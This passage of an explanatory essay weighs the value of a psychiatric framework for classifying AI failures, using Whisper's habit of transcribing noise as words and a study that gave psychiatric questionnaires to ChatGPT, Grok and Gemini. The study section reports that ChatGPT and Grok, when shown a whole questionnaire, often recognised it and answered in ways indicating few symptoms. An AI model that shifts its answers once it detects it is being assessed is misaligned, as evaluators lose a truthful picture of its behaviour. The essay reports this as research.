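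None of the 20 incidents involved sound. Two were ordinary software failures, a caching bug that exposed users' chat titles and a faulty trading program that lost $440 million in 2012. The framework defines a pathology as a persistent pattern that goes beyond "simple bugs", so it is unclear why it includes these two. A system that persistently transcribes noise as "thank you" would meet that definition, but a single invented word in a transcript would not.

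### The value of the psychiatric analogy

Watson and Hessami argue that psychiatrists have long classified persistent patterns of behaviour whose causes are only partly understood, and that psychiatric vocabulary could help researchers recognise similar patterns in machines, discuss them with policymakers and anticipate new ones. They prefer this vocabulary to engineers' fault trees because fault trees start from technical components instead of behaviour.

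Their idea of a cascade, in which one dysfunction sets off another, fits an AI scribe that carries its recogniser's mistakes into the medical note. But an engineer's diagram would work at least as well here, because people can often test the recognition and note-writing stages separately.

The analogy can also suggest experiments. Playing noise to a recogniser and counting the words it outputs is similar to a task psychiatric researchers give people, and it has produced some of the clearest evidence about Whisper. But an engineer could easily think to test a recogniser on noise without knowing about psychosis, so this is only modest support for the analogy's usefulness.

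One argument against the analogy is that measures designed for people may not mean the same thing for machines. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes therapy-style sessions with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, followed by standard psychiatric questionnaires. All three models' scores met the human cutoffs for several overlapping syndromes. Asking one question at a time could produce severe scores, but when ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire, they often identified it and gave answers that indicated few symptoms.

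According to the paper, the models' consistent stories about themselves challenge the view that models merely repeat patterns from text. But the scores are poor evidence of a disorder if presenting the same questions differently can change the diagnosis. The cutoffs set for humans would also need to be validated for machines before anyone could use them to interpret the scores.

Pantsar and Fabry worry more broadly that psychological language encourages people to credit software with beliefs, intentions and understanding. They also suspect that "hallucination" suits companies because it makes a product's defects sound less like mistakes. Other critics they cite object that the word stigmatises people who have hallucinations. These concerns also apply to "confabulation", since it is a psychiatric symptom too, and they apply even more to a list of 32 machine disorders.

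Readers are less likely to misunderstand "hallucination" when a writer defines it by the evidence an output lacks, because that definition doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. Using a psychiatric label in place of an explanation raises the risk. For example, a developer who diagnosed Whisper with Synthetic Confabulation would be led to the framework's suggested "therapy", which includes finding contradictions in a model's written reasoning, but Whisper doesn't write any reasoning. The measures that reduced the text it produces during silence, such as removing the gaps between stretches of speech and training it on noise with empty transcripts, came from studying how the recogniser handles sound.
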